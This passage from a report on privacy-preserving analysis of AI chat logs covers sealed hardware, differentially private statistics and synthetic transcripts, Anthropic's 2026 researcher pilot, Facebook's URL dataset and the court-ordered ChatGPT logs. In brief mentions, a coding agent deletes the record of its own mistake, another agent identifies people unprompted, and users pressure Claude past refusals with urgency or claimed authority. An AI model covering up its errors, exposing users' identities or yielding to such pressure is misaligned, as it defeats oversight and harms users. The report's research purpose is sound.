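All these guarantees depend on the developer running the software it says it runs. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) presents a system that lets outsiders check this. Google uses it for Recorder, an app that transcribes recordings on its Pixel phones, to learn what people record, such as meetings or reminders.

The system runs in a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts working memory so that even the computer's operator cannot read it, and issues signed evidence of which program is running.

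A phone whose owner has agreed to share data encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process the transcript and the ε and δ they must use. A key service, which also runs on sealed hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. One of them uses Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, to assign the transcript a topic. Another counts how often each topic occurs and adds noise, and only the noisy totals leave the sealed hardware.

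Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the key service's software and the policy appear in a public log. The source code is also public, so anyone can build the programs and confirm that they match the log. An analyst may change the question Gemma is asked at any time, because the noise is added afterwards. Even a question designed to single out one person would produce only a noisy total.

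*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system stops an operator from analysing the same data too often. The key service counts how many times each upload has contributed to a result and stores the count with the keys. An operator who erased the count to get more results would also erase the keys and lose access to the data.

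Even the choice of settings can leak information. Before adding noise, the system limits how many topics one upload may contribute to, and it sets this limit near the 83rd percentile of the data. Cheu and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants to know whether Alice's upload has one topic or two, where the second would be embarrassing. The attacker mixes it with 82 fake uploads that have one topic and 17 that have two. When the uploads are sorted by number of topics, Alice's is the 83rd of 100, so the limit reveals how many topics hers has. To prevent this, the system adds noise when it calculates the limit, and uses a separate random part of the data for this step so that the total ε does not rise.

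Cheu and colleagues do not treat a minimum group size as a substitute for noise, because the operator could fill groups with fake uploads. They plan to offer a minimum only to customers who trust the operator not to do this.

The two accounts differ on what the guarantee protects. Lagzdin and Ramage report ε = 1 for each user of Recorder, but Cheu and colleagues say the guarantee currently protects each upload from a device. These agree only if each user uploads once. Someone whose phone uploaded 30 times could have a total ε of 30. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the system protect a group of a user's uploads as one unit, such as all those from one week.

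Outsiders also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer not to help the operator. The operator might still learn something from the length of the encrypted files, how long a program runs, or how it uses memory, and Cheu and colleagues have not yet prevented this. Outsiders also cannot verify that the operator deletes the encrypted uploads on time.

Recorder is an easier case than most chatbots because its transcripts start on the user's phone, while a chatbot company usually already has readable conversations on its own servers. With sealed hardware, the company could prove that it calculated a published figure as promised, but not that nobody had read the original logs.

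### A synthetic table that answers many questions

Urania puts each conversation in one cluster, so it cannot easily show how two features of a conversation are related. For example, a researcher might want to know how often health workers who ask about a workplace dispute also ask about medication. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of such questions and builds a table to answer them.

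A model first identifies the details the questions require, such as occupation and topic. For each detail, the system builds a tree of categories, from broad to narrow. Some categories come from the conversations and must pass a noisy threshold. A model uses its general knowledge to suggest others that the threshold may have removed. The system then labels every conversation, counts how often the labels occur alone and in small combinations, adds noise to these counts, and generates a table of invented conversations that matches the noisy counts. Researchers can query this table any number of times without increasing ε.

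Chen and colleagues tested the method on WildChat using questions with definite answers. An AI agent saw only what each system had released. "Flat-Open" is a simpler method that takes a single level of categories from the data.

| ε | SHIP, correct | Flat-Open, correct | Urania, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 53.3% | 46.3% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 58.7% | 45.3% | 7.0% |

The share of questions SHIP answered correctly was, on average, 12.7 percentage points higher than the best rival's. On broader questions that needed a written report, its average lead in F1 was 9 points. The gain over Urania is larger but less meaningful, since Urania is meant to discover topics rather than answer a fixed list of questions. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the answer key used the same three-level structure as SHIP, which may have helped SHIP.

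SHIP did slightly better at ε = 1 than at ε = 10, although the lower value requires much more noise. Most of its mistakes on WildChat therefore probably came from something other than noise, such as poor categories or wrong labels. For questions like these, a developer might improve results more by labelling better than by weakening the privacy guarantee.

The method failed on questions about the order of events. Chen and colleagues created conversations that moved through several topics and asked how often each complete sequence occurred. Even at ε = 10, SHIP made the sequences look shorter than they were, because most long sequences occurred too rarely to pass the threshold, even though each topic was common. In the nurse's case, the table could show that some people ask about both a work dispute and medication, but it would probably omit the longer sequence of work dispute, sleep, stress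 and lithium.

### Synthetic transcripts

A developer can also generate synthetic transcripts instead of table rows. One method trains a language model on real transcripts with differential privacy, then uses it to generate new ones.

Training normally adjusts the model a little after each batch of examples. For each transcript, the software calculates a gradient, a list of changes that would make the model more likely to write that text. An unusual transcript can have a very large gradient, which is one reason models memorise unusual passages. Private training shrinks any gradient g whose length exceeds a limit C, and adds random noise before it changes the model. For a batch of about B transcripts, the change is proportional to

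(1/B) × (Σ g × min(1, C/|g|) + noise)

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC in every direction, and the developer chooses σ to reach the desired ε over all of training. If σ = 1 and 500 transcripts in a batch push the model in the same direction, their combined push can reach 500 times the typical noise, while the nurse's transcript alone can push no harder than the typical noise. The model therefore learns how people ask for help with a written warning, but is unlikely to learn that one of them works nights on a dialysis unit.

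After training, the developer can generate any number of synthetic transcripts without increasing ε. To protect each user rather than each conversation, the developer has to combine each user's real transcripts and limit their joint effect on the model.

The second method, private evolution, needs no training, so a developer can use a model that it can only query. It works in rounds:

1. The model writes, say, 1,000 invented transcripts from a general instruction.
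2. Software compares each real transcript with the invented ones and gives one vote to the closest match.
3. The developer adds noise to the votes and keeps the invented transcripts with the most.
4. The model writes variations on these, and the next round begins.

The nurse's transcript would add one vote to something like "a hospital worker replies to a complaint". The generating model never receives her words. With ε = 1 per round, the noise usually changes a vote count by no more than 3, but the total over ten rounds is ε = 10.

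Private evolution can only select from text the model generates. If users have invented a new way to get round a chatbot's safety rules, the votes from their transcripts will go to the most similar trick the model has produced, and the new one may never appear. Private training can in principle teach a model something new, but only if it occurs in enough transcripts to stand out from the noise.

A developer can also combine a private table, which sets the mix of topics and users, with a privately trained model that writes a transcript for each row. Chen and colleagues tested tables like those in an earlier Google method that generates synthetic text using categories fixed in advance. On WildChat, answers drawn from these tables were correct for only 35–39% of the questions with definite answers. Transcripts written from such a table may read well but misrepresent how common each kind of conversation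 is.

A synthetic transcript may also describe a real person by chance. The model could generate a conversation with a 52-year-old dialysis nurse who takes lithium, and the manager of a real nurse who fits that description might believe the transcript is hers. Differential privacy limits how much her own conversation can raise the chance of this, but it does not prevent the coincidence or the manager's mistake.

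Auditors can plant test records here too, by adding invented transcripts to the training data and looking for traces of them in the synthetic transcripts the model generates. A record that begins like an ordinary request and ends with an unusual detail, such as a made-up locker code, works better than a string of random characters. The model will rarely produce anything like a random string, even if it has memorised it. Synthetic transcripts will often begin like the ordinary request, which gives the model more chances to repeat the code. To estimate a lower limit for ε, auditors have to repeat the training with and without the record, or plant many different records at once.

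### Adding noise word by word

Noisy rewriting starts from a real transcript and randomly replaces its words. Unlike synthetic generation, it keeps one released text for each real conversation. In the simplest version, the software has a vocabulary of V words, keeps each original word with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + V − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the other words at random. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and ε = 1 per word, it keeps about one word in 3,700, so nothing readable remains. To keep 69% of the words, it needs ε = 10 per word.

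The ε values add up over the whole text. At ε = 10 per word, a chat with 45 words from the user has a total ε of 450, and an interview with 800 words of answers has a total of 8,000. A system with ε = 10 per word therefore gives the whole transcript almost no formal protection. If the developer limited the total for the interview to 10, each word would have an ε of 0.0125, and its replacement would be almost completely random.

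Many methods are more likely to replace a word with a similar one, so "nurse" becomes "midwife" more often than "carpet". This preserves more of the text's meaning but weakens the guarantee for dissimilar words. A reader would struggle to tell whether the original word was "nurse" or "midwife", but could more easily tell whether it was "nurse" or "pilot". A reader can also guess the occupation from the surrounding words, such as mentions of a ward, a patient and a night shift, whatever word replaces it.

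A language model can produce smoother text than word replacement by paraphrasing the transcript while software limits how strongly the original affects each word. The ε values still add up with every word the model writes, so the privacy guarantee weakens as the paraphrase gets longer. In the tests on Anthropic's interviews, word replacement destroyed the content at its strictest setting and left some people identifiable at its loosest.

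## What can safety researchers still learn from protected logs?

Researchers can use protected logs to estimate how common something is, but the logs are much less useful for examining a rare failure or finding out whether one actor was behind many sessions. To find out what share of users ask a chatbot about self-harm, a researcher needs only a count. To understand why a coding agent deleted the record of its own mistake, they need the prompts, tool calls and replies that led up to it. If someone splits an attack on a hospital's network into 200 harmless-looking requests, a researcher can detect it only by linking the requests to one source.

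| Form of release | How common is it? | What does a rare failure look like? | Is one actor behind many sessions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with a pseudonym | Yes, if the sample is large and representative | Yes | Yes, within one account |
| Transcripts without a pseudonym | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Only by guessing from the text |
| Labels per conversation | Yes, if the labels are accurate | No | Only with a pseudonym |
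| Cluster summaries | Roughly | Only if enough people run into it | No |
| Noisy statistics | Yes, unless it is rare | No | No |
| Synthetic transcripts | Roughly | Probably not | No |

A pseudonym that lets researchers link an attacker's chats would also link a nurse's question about lithium to her cover letter. Donated transcripts avoid this privacy problem because the donors have agreed to take part, but people who plan attacks are unlikely to donate their chats.

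### Rare events

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves a certain kind of misuse. A sample of 250,000 conversations will contain 2.5 cases on average, and there is an 8% chance that it contains none. If the developer publishes only groups of at least 50 conversations, these cases will be too few to form their own group. A sample of 5 million would contain 50 cases on average, but has only about a 52% chance of containing at least 50. For a 95% chance, the developer needs about 6.2 million conversations.

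In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a minimum group size of 50 hides most patterns rarer than one conversation in 5,000. Yet rare harms can affect many people. If users held 100 million conversations a week, misuse in one of every 100,000 would amount to 1,000 cases a week. Anthropic made the same point in its study of conversations that may undermine users' control over their decisions.

Differential privacy has a similar effect. Suppose the developer protects each user at ε = 1 and counts up to ten conversations per user. The noise added to the count will then be smaller than 30 about 95% of the time.

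| Conversations analysed | Expected cases | Does a minimum of 50 let them through? | Expected cases with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 2.5 | No | 2.5 ± 30 |
| 1 million | 10 | No | 10 ± 30 |
| 5 million | 50 | About half the time | 50 ± 30 |
| 50 million | 500 | Yes | 500 ± 30 |

In the smallest sample, nobody could tell whether there was any misuse. To keep the noise to 10% of the count or less, the developer would need 300 cases, which would take 30 million conversations, or 300 million at ε = 0.1. Counting users instead of conversations would reduce the noise to 3, but that is still more than the 2.5 cases in the smallest sample. Noisy descriptions also lose uncommon subjects. Urania dropped more than 90% of the topics at its strictest setting.

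The limit of ten also means that 5,000 attempts from one account count as ten. If someone spreads the attempts evenly over 500 accounts, all 5,000 count, but the total doesn't show that one person owns the accounts.

A larger sample does not correct labelling errors. Suppose a model looks for the misuse and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a sample of 250,000, it will flag about 250 harmless conversations and two or three real cases. That group exceeds a minimum size of 50, so the developer would publish a category of misuse in which 99% of the conversations are harmless. Anyone who could read 20 of them would probably notice the problem. A developer could also search all its traffic and study only what the model flags, but the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for half of those conversations to be real cases.

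Anthropic's safety staff can work around most of these limits, because their version of Insights has no minimum group size and lets them trace results to accounts. If they see a suspicious group of three conversations, they can find out whether the conversations came from three accounts or one. Outside researchers receive results only from the research version, which does not let even Anthropic's employees read the conversations behind a category, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*

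### How the 2026 pilot worked

Anthropic began its pilot for outside researchers in February 2026 with three groups it already knew: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, and Anthropic's staff helped with the wording. The groups then tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text, and had a final chance to revise the questions.

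After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the researchers' questions on about 250,000 conversations for each research group, all from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai, while METR studied sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers received only descriptions of groups and tables of counts. METR's sample included only people who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

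Before handing over the results, Anthropic's staff removed or edited cluster descriptions that explained how users had got round Claude's safeguards, but kept most descriptions of what misusers were trying to do. According to Anthropic, these changes affected the following shares of the results.

| Research group | Clusters removed or edited | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
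| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one question that Anthropic withdrew entirely because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions. A researcher who studies why safeguards fail would probably most want the clusters that describe ways around them, though it is reasonable to withhold those clusters from data that anyone can download.

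Anthropic could review the groups' work only for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information, and information that would help people break its rules. It asked for some corrections to how the groups described its method but had no other say in their findings. However, it made the final decision on which data to share.

### What the three groups found

The Stanford group has published the fullest results, in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They had Claude rate how much harm a mistake could do in each of 249,834 chats, and found that 56% of tasks were consequential or high-stakes, such as work on a contract. The user led the work in 72% of conversations. About half of conversations contained friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and users tried to resolve it in 79% of those.

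The 56% excludes the 34% of conversations in which the user had no task for Claude. About 37% of all conversations involved consequential or high-stakes tasks. Anthropic overlooks this in its summary of the study, which describes "over half of Claude conversations" as involving consequential tasks.

Users with adversarial aims caused the friction in 0.6% of conversations that had any, which would be about 750 conversations in the whole sample. One cluster describes users who answered refusals with urgency, emotional pressure or claims of authority. A safety researcher can learn from this that people use such tactics, but not what they asked for or which wording, if any, worked.

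Shao and colleagues also could not follow people from one chat to the next. They found that users started again in only 0.8% of conversations with friction, but this figure excludes anyone who gave up and opened a new chat. The tables relate two features at a time, so a researcher can see how often high-stakes tasks involve friction, but not how often they both involve friction and end with the user copying the answer unchanged.

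In the Oxford group's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These patterns do not show whether Claude influenced users or users influenced Claude. Claude also judged its own warmth and the users' mood from the same text, so some of the connection could come from how it labels conversations.

METR's early results suggest that newer Claude models save programmers more time than older ones. METR asked Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and found that such estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Neither METR nor the Oxford group had finished its write-up when Anthropic announced these results on 26 August.

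### Do the categories mean what they say?

All these findings rely on Claude's judgement of conversations that nobody outside Anthropic can read. Small changes in a question's wording can put conversations in the wrong category, so Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Testing questions on WildChat helped less than Anthropic had hoped. People use WildChat more for casual and creative purposes, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

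Questions that force an answer are a common cause of false findings. In Anthropic's example, researchers ask Claude for each user's attitude to running, and Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations must prefer sitting down and so dislikes running. Similarly, if researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in all of them. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to select conversations with a separate classifier first.

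The descriptions also tend to exaggerate problems, partly because the instructions for the describing model slightly favour clusters that clearly show harmful behaviour. Ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". This helps safety staff who want to miss as little as possible, but it misleads anyone who treats the size of a cluster as the rate of a harm. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends using multiple-choice questions instead to measure how common something is.

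When Tamkin and colleagues checked the original system, they found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. They tested only questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic warns against citing that figure for questions about Claude's behaviour or a user's feelings, the questions a safety researcher is most likely to ask.

Shao and colleagues checked the model's labels on WildChat by labelling ten conversations by hand for each question. The model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the instructions until all ten matched. Because they had adjusted the instructions to fit those ten conversations, the final agreement is weak evidence of accuracy on others. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of 69%.

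They then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers were spread over the categories. An even spread shows the model isn't giving the same answer for every conversation, but a model that picked categories at random would get the best possible score.

If researchers know how often a model makes mistakes, they can correct a count with a standard formula:

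true share = (p − f) / (s − f)

Here p is the share of conversations the model labels as having a feature, s is the share of conversations with the feature that it catches, and f is the share of conversations without it that it labels by mistake. If the model labels conversations as high-stakes with p = 12%, s = 90% and f = 5%, the true share is about 8%. If f is 4% instead, the true share rises only to about 9%.

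For rare misuse, the correction is too sensitive to errors in f to be useful. Suppose the true rate is one in 100,000, s is 90% and f is 0.1%. A researcher who believes f is 0.09% would get a rate twelve times too high, and one who believes it is 0.11% would get a negative rate. Measuring f precisely enough to avoid such errors would mean checking the labels on a huge number of conversations from the same logs.

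METR could check its labels when it worked with its own staff's transcripts. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) explains that when an agent starts other agents, the instructions it writes for them can look like messages typed by a person. METR therefore checked 100 messages labelled as human from its most advanced user and found no obvious errors, which suggests an error rate below about 3% for that user. METR could not do this in the pilot. It could still compare its results with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a similar study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, but the comparison would not reveal any mistakes that Claude made in both studies.

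### The Facebook URLs dataset

Researchers faced many of the same difficulties with a dataset that Facebook released in February 2020. Two professors, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, had set up Social Science One to arrange access to company data for academics. Their paper *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* describes a dataset of more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web addresses (URLs) that people had shared on Facebook. For each URL, the data gave the number of users who had viewed, clicked on or shared it, broken down by month, country, age and gender, and for Americans also by political leaning.

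King and Persily expected the work to take two months, but it took twenty, mostly because of negotiations over privacy. They thought grouped data, vetted researchers and audits would be enough protection. Facebook wanted differential privacy, and King and Persily accepted it as "a technological solution to a political problem".

Facebook added Gaussian noise to the counts. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), Facebook included a URL only if its number of public shares, plus a little Laplace noise, was above 100. The URLs had no such protection, because users had already posted them publicly. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* says the main guarantee covered a single action, such as one click, and protection was weaker for everything one user did.

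#### What the noise cost

The noise hardly affected figures for popular websites but made those for small ones imprecise. *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021) estimates that links to Fox News received between 22.2 and 22.3 billion views. For 130 links that fact-checkers had rated false, all from one small site, the range was 0.56 to 2.0 million.

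Adding up many small counts also adds up their noise. In one country, a URL could have separate counts for three gender categories, seven age groups and 31 months, or 651 in all. If each has equal and independent noise, their sum has about 26 times as much noise as a single count (the square root of 651). Meta therefore suggested using only the months soon after someone first posted a link, when most people saw it.

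Noise can also bias a comparison. Suppose a researcher uses noisy view counts to predict how often people share a link. If the noise varies as much as the true counts, a simple regression will give only half the real effect. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that noise can also exaggerate an effect or reverse its direction. They developed corrections that remove these biases but leave the results less certain. Noise can make ratios unreliable too, by pushing a small denominator close to zero. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) therefore checked that its denominators were large compared with the noise.

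#### The sharing threshold

The threshold of 100 shares distorted some results more than the noise did. *Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) compared Facebook's dataset with browsing records from a representative panel run by the research company Nielsen. In December 2018, fake news sites received 10% of clicks in Facebook's data but 2.5% in Nielsen's.

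People are more likely to share fake news publicly than shopping pages or personal links. Facebook's dataset included 84% of the fake news links in Nielsen's sample, compared with 50% of other news links and 23% of the rest. When Allen and colleagues kept only the matching links, the proportion of fake news in Nielsen's data rose from 2.5% to 7%.

A minimum group size could distort AI logs in the same way. If users who cheat on coursework all make similar requests, while people with health worries each describe a different problem, the cheating will form large clusters and the health questions may disappear. Publishing more data would not correct this if the threshold rose in proportion. Allen and colleagues suggested relying on noise alone, or naming only the website when a link falls below the threshold. Anthropic similarly merges small clusters instead of dropping them.

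#### The missing users

In September 2021, Facebook admitted that it had left about half of its US users out of data it gave to researchers. Alba (2021), in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, reported that the data covered only people who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Researchers had used it for about two years. Bailey and colleagues had to add a note to their paper saying that its results applied only to the half of users included in the data.

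According to The Independent, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered that users were missing from the dataset when he compared it with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts. Nobody could have found this by studying the published noise levels, because they described only the error Facebook had deliberately added.

Allen and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with corrected data in an addendum. The share of clicks on fake news fell from 10% to 7%, which matched the Nielsen figure after filtering. The mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was. The corrected dataset still overstated fake news about threefold because the threshold remained.

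### Are aggregates enough?

Some conclude from these projects that grouped data is enough for most questions of public interest. A government, for example, does not need anyone's transcript to find out whether people use chatbots for legal advice, or whether this is becoming more common. King and Persily wrote that analysing the noisy Facebook data would usually be like "having a large sample rather than the entire dataset", though they accepted that the noise would rule out some valid questions about small groups. Anthropic concluded that outsiders had so far been able to study its platform independently without compromising privacy.

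Others conclude that real oversight requires some access to the underlying records. A developer could accidentally leave out half its users, or phrase a question in a way that misses a problem, and the published tables might still look normal. Outsiders can check the tables against surveys and donated chats, as Giglietto did with the statistics Facebook made public, but rare misuse will seldom appear in surveys or donated chats.

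Some kinds of oversight already involve deeper access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw non-public evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as the pilot's researchers had to trust Claude's labels. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to give embedded outside evaluators access to data comparable to what Anthropic's internal risk teams have. The plan doesn't specify whether this would include users' conversations.

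There is a strong case for using aggregates to study common behaviour, provided that someone has checked the labels against real conversations. If a reviewer read 100 random conversations for each of Stanford's 17 questions and found that 90 of the labels for one question were correct, the true accuracy for that question would probably be between 82% and 95%. The whole check would require at most 1,700 conversations, or 0.7% of the sample, and could take place in a secure environment.

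A random check would almost never include rare failures or coordinated misuse, so someone has to read the particular conversations in which they happened, and sometimes other sessions from the same account. Those records may contain the most private details, since a chatbot's worst failures can involve people who came to it in a crisis.

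## Can limits on who sees the logs make up for weak anonymisation?

Limits on access can make up for much of what redaction misses, because the nurse's manager cannot recognise her in a transcript he never sees. They protect her less well against someone who steals the logs, and hardly at all against a court that orders the developer to hand them over. Developers and researchers have four main alternatives to publishing the logs.

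| Arrangement | Against a careless or curious researcher | Against a thief | Against a court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract that forbids re-identification | Deters deliberate attempts, but not accidents | None, and every recipient's copy is another target | None |
| A secure environment | Prevents copying, but not reading and remembering | Some, because there is only one extra copy and it is guarded | None |
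| Researchers' code, run by the developer | Strong, if someone checks the results | No extra copy, but the original logs remain | None for the original logs |
| Logs donated by users | None, because the researcher reads the text | Depends on the researcher's security | Usually none |

### Contracts

A contract can forbid researchers from identifying anyone, passing the data on or keeping it after a project ends. For example, everyone who downloads LMSYS-Chat-1M agrees not to identify people. The risk of a lawsuit or a damaged career will deter most researchers, but a developer can rarely tell whether someone has broken the agreement. Each attempt in Li's attack on Anthropic's interviews took about four minutes and needed only a model with web search.

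A researcher can also break such a promise by accident. Ko and colleagues found that an AI agent may identify people during an ordinary analysis task without being asked to. And the promise does not bind a thief who steals a researcher's laptop.

A law can bind people who never signed a contract. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. It provides a defence for people who test the de-identification in the public interest and promptly report what they find, which would cover work like Li's.

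### Secure environments

In a secure environment, the logs stay on a controlled system. Researchers apply for access with a specific project and log in to a computer that has no internet connection and doesn't let them take files away. Staff check every table and quotation before releasing it. Statistics offices have long given researchers access to tax and health records this way.

Limits on access don't stop researchers from remembering what they read. Someone who recalls a log about a night nurse on a small town's dialysis unit can look at the hospital's staff page at home. An AI model inside the environment may not need the web, because it can identify some people from what it learned in training, as Wen and Li found.

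Limiting access helps mainly because very few people read the logs, and those few are unlikely to know the users. Suppose a team reads 10,000 random transcripts from a service with 300 million users, and each reader knows 600 of those users. Each transcript has a 1 in 500,000 chance of coming from someone its reader knows, so the chance that anyone on the team reads a conversation by someone they know is about 2%. If the developer published the same transcripts, all the users' friends and colleagues could read them.

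This calculation assumes that researchers read at random. A researcher who can search the logs for "dialysis" can deliberately look for a neighbour, so the environment should record every search.

Keeping the logs in one place also reduces the risk of theft. If 50 researchers each download a copy, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of being stolen within a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 40%. If the logs stay in a single environment with the same security, the chance is 1%. That environment may attract more determined thieves, though, because it can hold far more data than any one researcher would download.

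### Running researchers' code on logs they never see

A developer can let researchers analyse the logs without reading them. It gives them a mock dataset with the same structure as the real logs but invented contents, which they use to write and test their code. The developer's staff then check the code, run it on the real logs and return the results. Anthropic's 2026 pilot worked similarly, except that the researchers wrote questions for Claude instead of code.

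The results can still identify someone. A short program could count the conversations that mention lithium, a dialysis unit and a particular town. If the count is one, a researcher who knows the nurse learns what she asked about. Staff therefore have to check the results as well as the code, including what several results reveal together. Differential privacy suits this arrangement because a privacy budget can limit the total leakage from all the programs a researcher submits.

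OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this kind of research, has tried it in two cases. In one, outside researchers studied how the video platform Dailymotion recommends videos, as part of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content online. In the other, OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They ran a test in sealed hardware designed to keep the developer's model and the institute's questions private from each other. The trial used public stand-ins for both and no user data. The Dailymotion project used the platform's own records, but these concerned videos rather than conversations. Neither case therefore shows how well staff could check results drawn from private chats.

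Researchers who never see the logs also have to trust the developer to run their code on complete data. For about two years, nobody noticed that users were missing from Facebook's dataset. Sealed hardware could prove which program ran, but not that the developer had supplied all the logs.

### Donated logs

Users can also give researchers their own logs. European law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, so researchers do not need the developer's permission. Donation works well for studying how willing people use a chatbot over time, but it relies on consent instead of anonymity. The researcher may read everything in the logs, including the email of the nurse's manager, who has not consented to its release.

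Software on the donor's own device can reduce this risk by removing names before upload and letting the donor delete whole conversations. But deletions make the sample less representative, because people will tend to delete the conversations they find most embarrassing.

A court may order researchers to hand over donated logs, just as it may order a developer to. In the United States, a certificate of confidentiality gives many health-related studies some protection. It bars researchers from disclosing participants' sensitive data in legal proceedings unless the participants consent. The certificate does not cover the developer's copy of the same conversations.

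### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

A developer has little control over its logs once a court demands them, as a copyright case in New York shows. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news publishers later joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence of how the system used their articles.

According to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these logs. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million and said it would remove identifying details with its own tool. The plaintiffs accepted the smaller sample but reserved the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

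The plaintiffs objected the next day, and on 7 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that even conversations without any of the plaintiffs' content could matter, because OpenAI was arguing that its use of the articles was fair. District Judge Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026, finding that no legal authority required her to choose the least burdensome method.

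The court relied on three safeguards for users' privacy: cutting the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, de-identifying them, and issuing a protective order. A protective order limits who may see evidence and what they may use it for. A judge can punish violations as contempt of court, so it is a stronger deterrent than most contracts. But it doesn't make users any harder to identify from their transcripts, and it would not stop a thief who broke into a law firm's computers.

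OpenAI told the court that de-identification leaves in content that is private but does not identify anyone. The nurse's question about lithium would be an example. The reduction to 20 million conversations protects only the people outside the sample. If the tool missed a name in one of every 1,000 conversations, 20,000 of the 20 million would still contain a name.

Stein also gave users' privacy less weight than the privacy of people in secretly recorded phone calls had received in an earlier case, because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given OpenAI their data. That reasoning does not apply to people such as the nurse's manager, who appear in a conversation only because someone else pasted in their words.

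OpenAI's October offer was like the arrangement in which a developer runs researchers' code. It would have exposed far fewer conversations. But the National Law Review points out that a party that controls the search tools also controls the evidence, and the other side cannot check whether the results are complete.

The publishers now say their distrust was justified. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that on 9 July 2026 they asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding datasets and logs. A lawyer for several of the newspapers said OpenAI had misrepresented its ability to search its training data and logs for their articles for two years. The publishers also allege that OpenAI made the data it handed over unfit for analysis, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara,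 2026). OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users, according to *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (24matins, 2026).

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Deleting logs is the surest protection against a court order, but only before a lawsuit makes them potential evidence. From May to September 2025, the same court required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete.

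According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI reported in a brief of 23 October 2026 that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim copying in a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI added that the publishers' own experts had found similarly low rates. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would have had a 79% chance of containing no instances, which helps explain why the plaintiffs wanted so many logs. But at the rate OpenAI reported, about 830,000 conversations have to be handed over for each instance found.

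On 2 November the publishers were still waiting for the judge to decide whether to settle the main questions without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

### When European law treats logs as anonymous

A university that receives anonymous logs can use them without following the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does not apply to anonymous data. Data is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if nobody can identify the person it relates to by "means reasonably likely to be used". Those means exclude methods that are illegal or impossible, or that take disproportionate time, money or labour. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it does not have to be zero.

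The answer can differ between organisations. The leading case, *EDPS v SRB*, began after the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not access the list matching codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions' use of personal data, objected that the SRB had not told people their comments might go to Deloitte.

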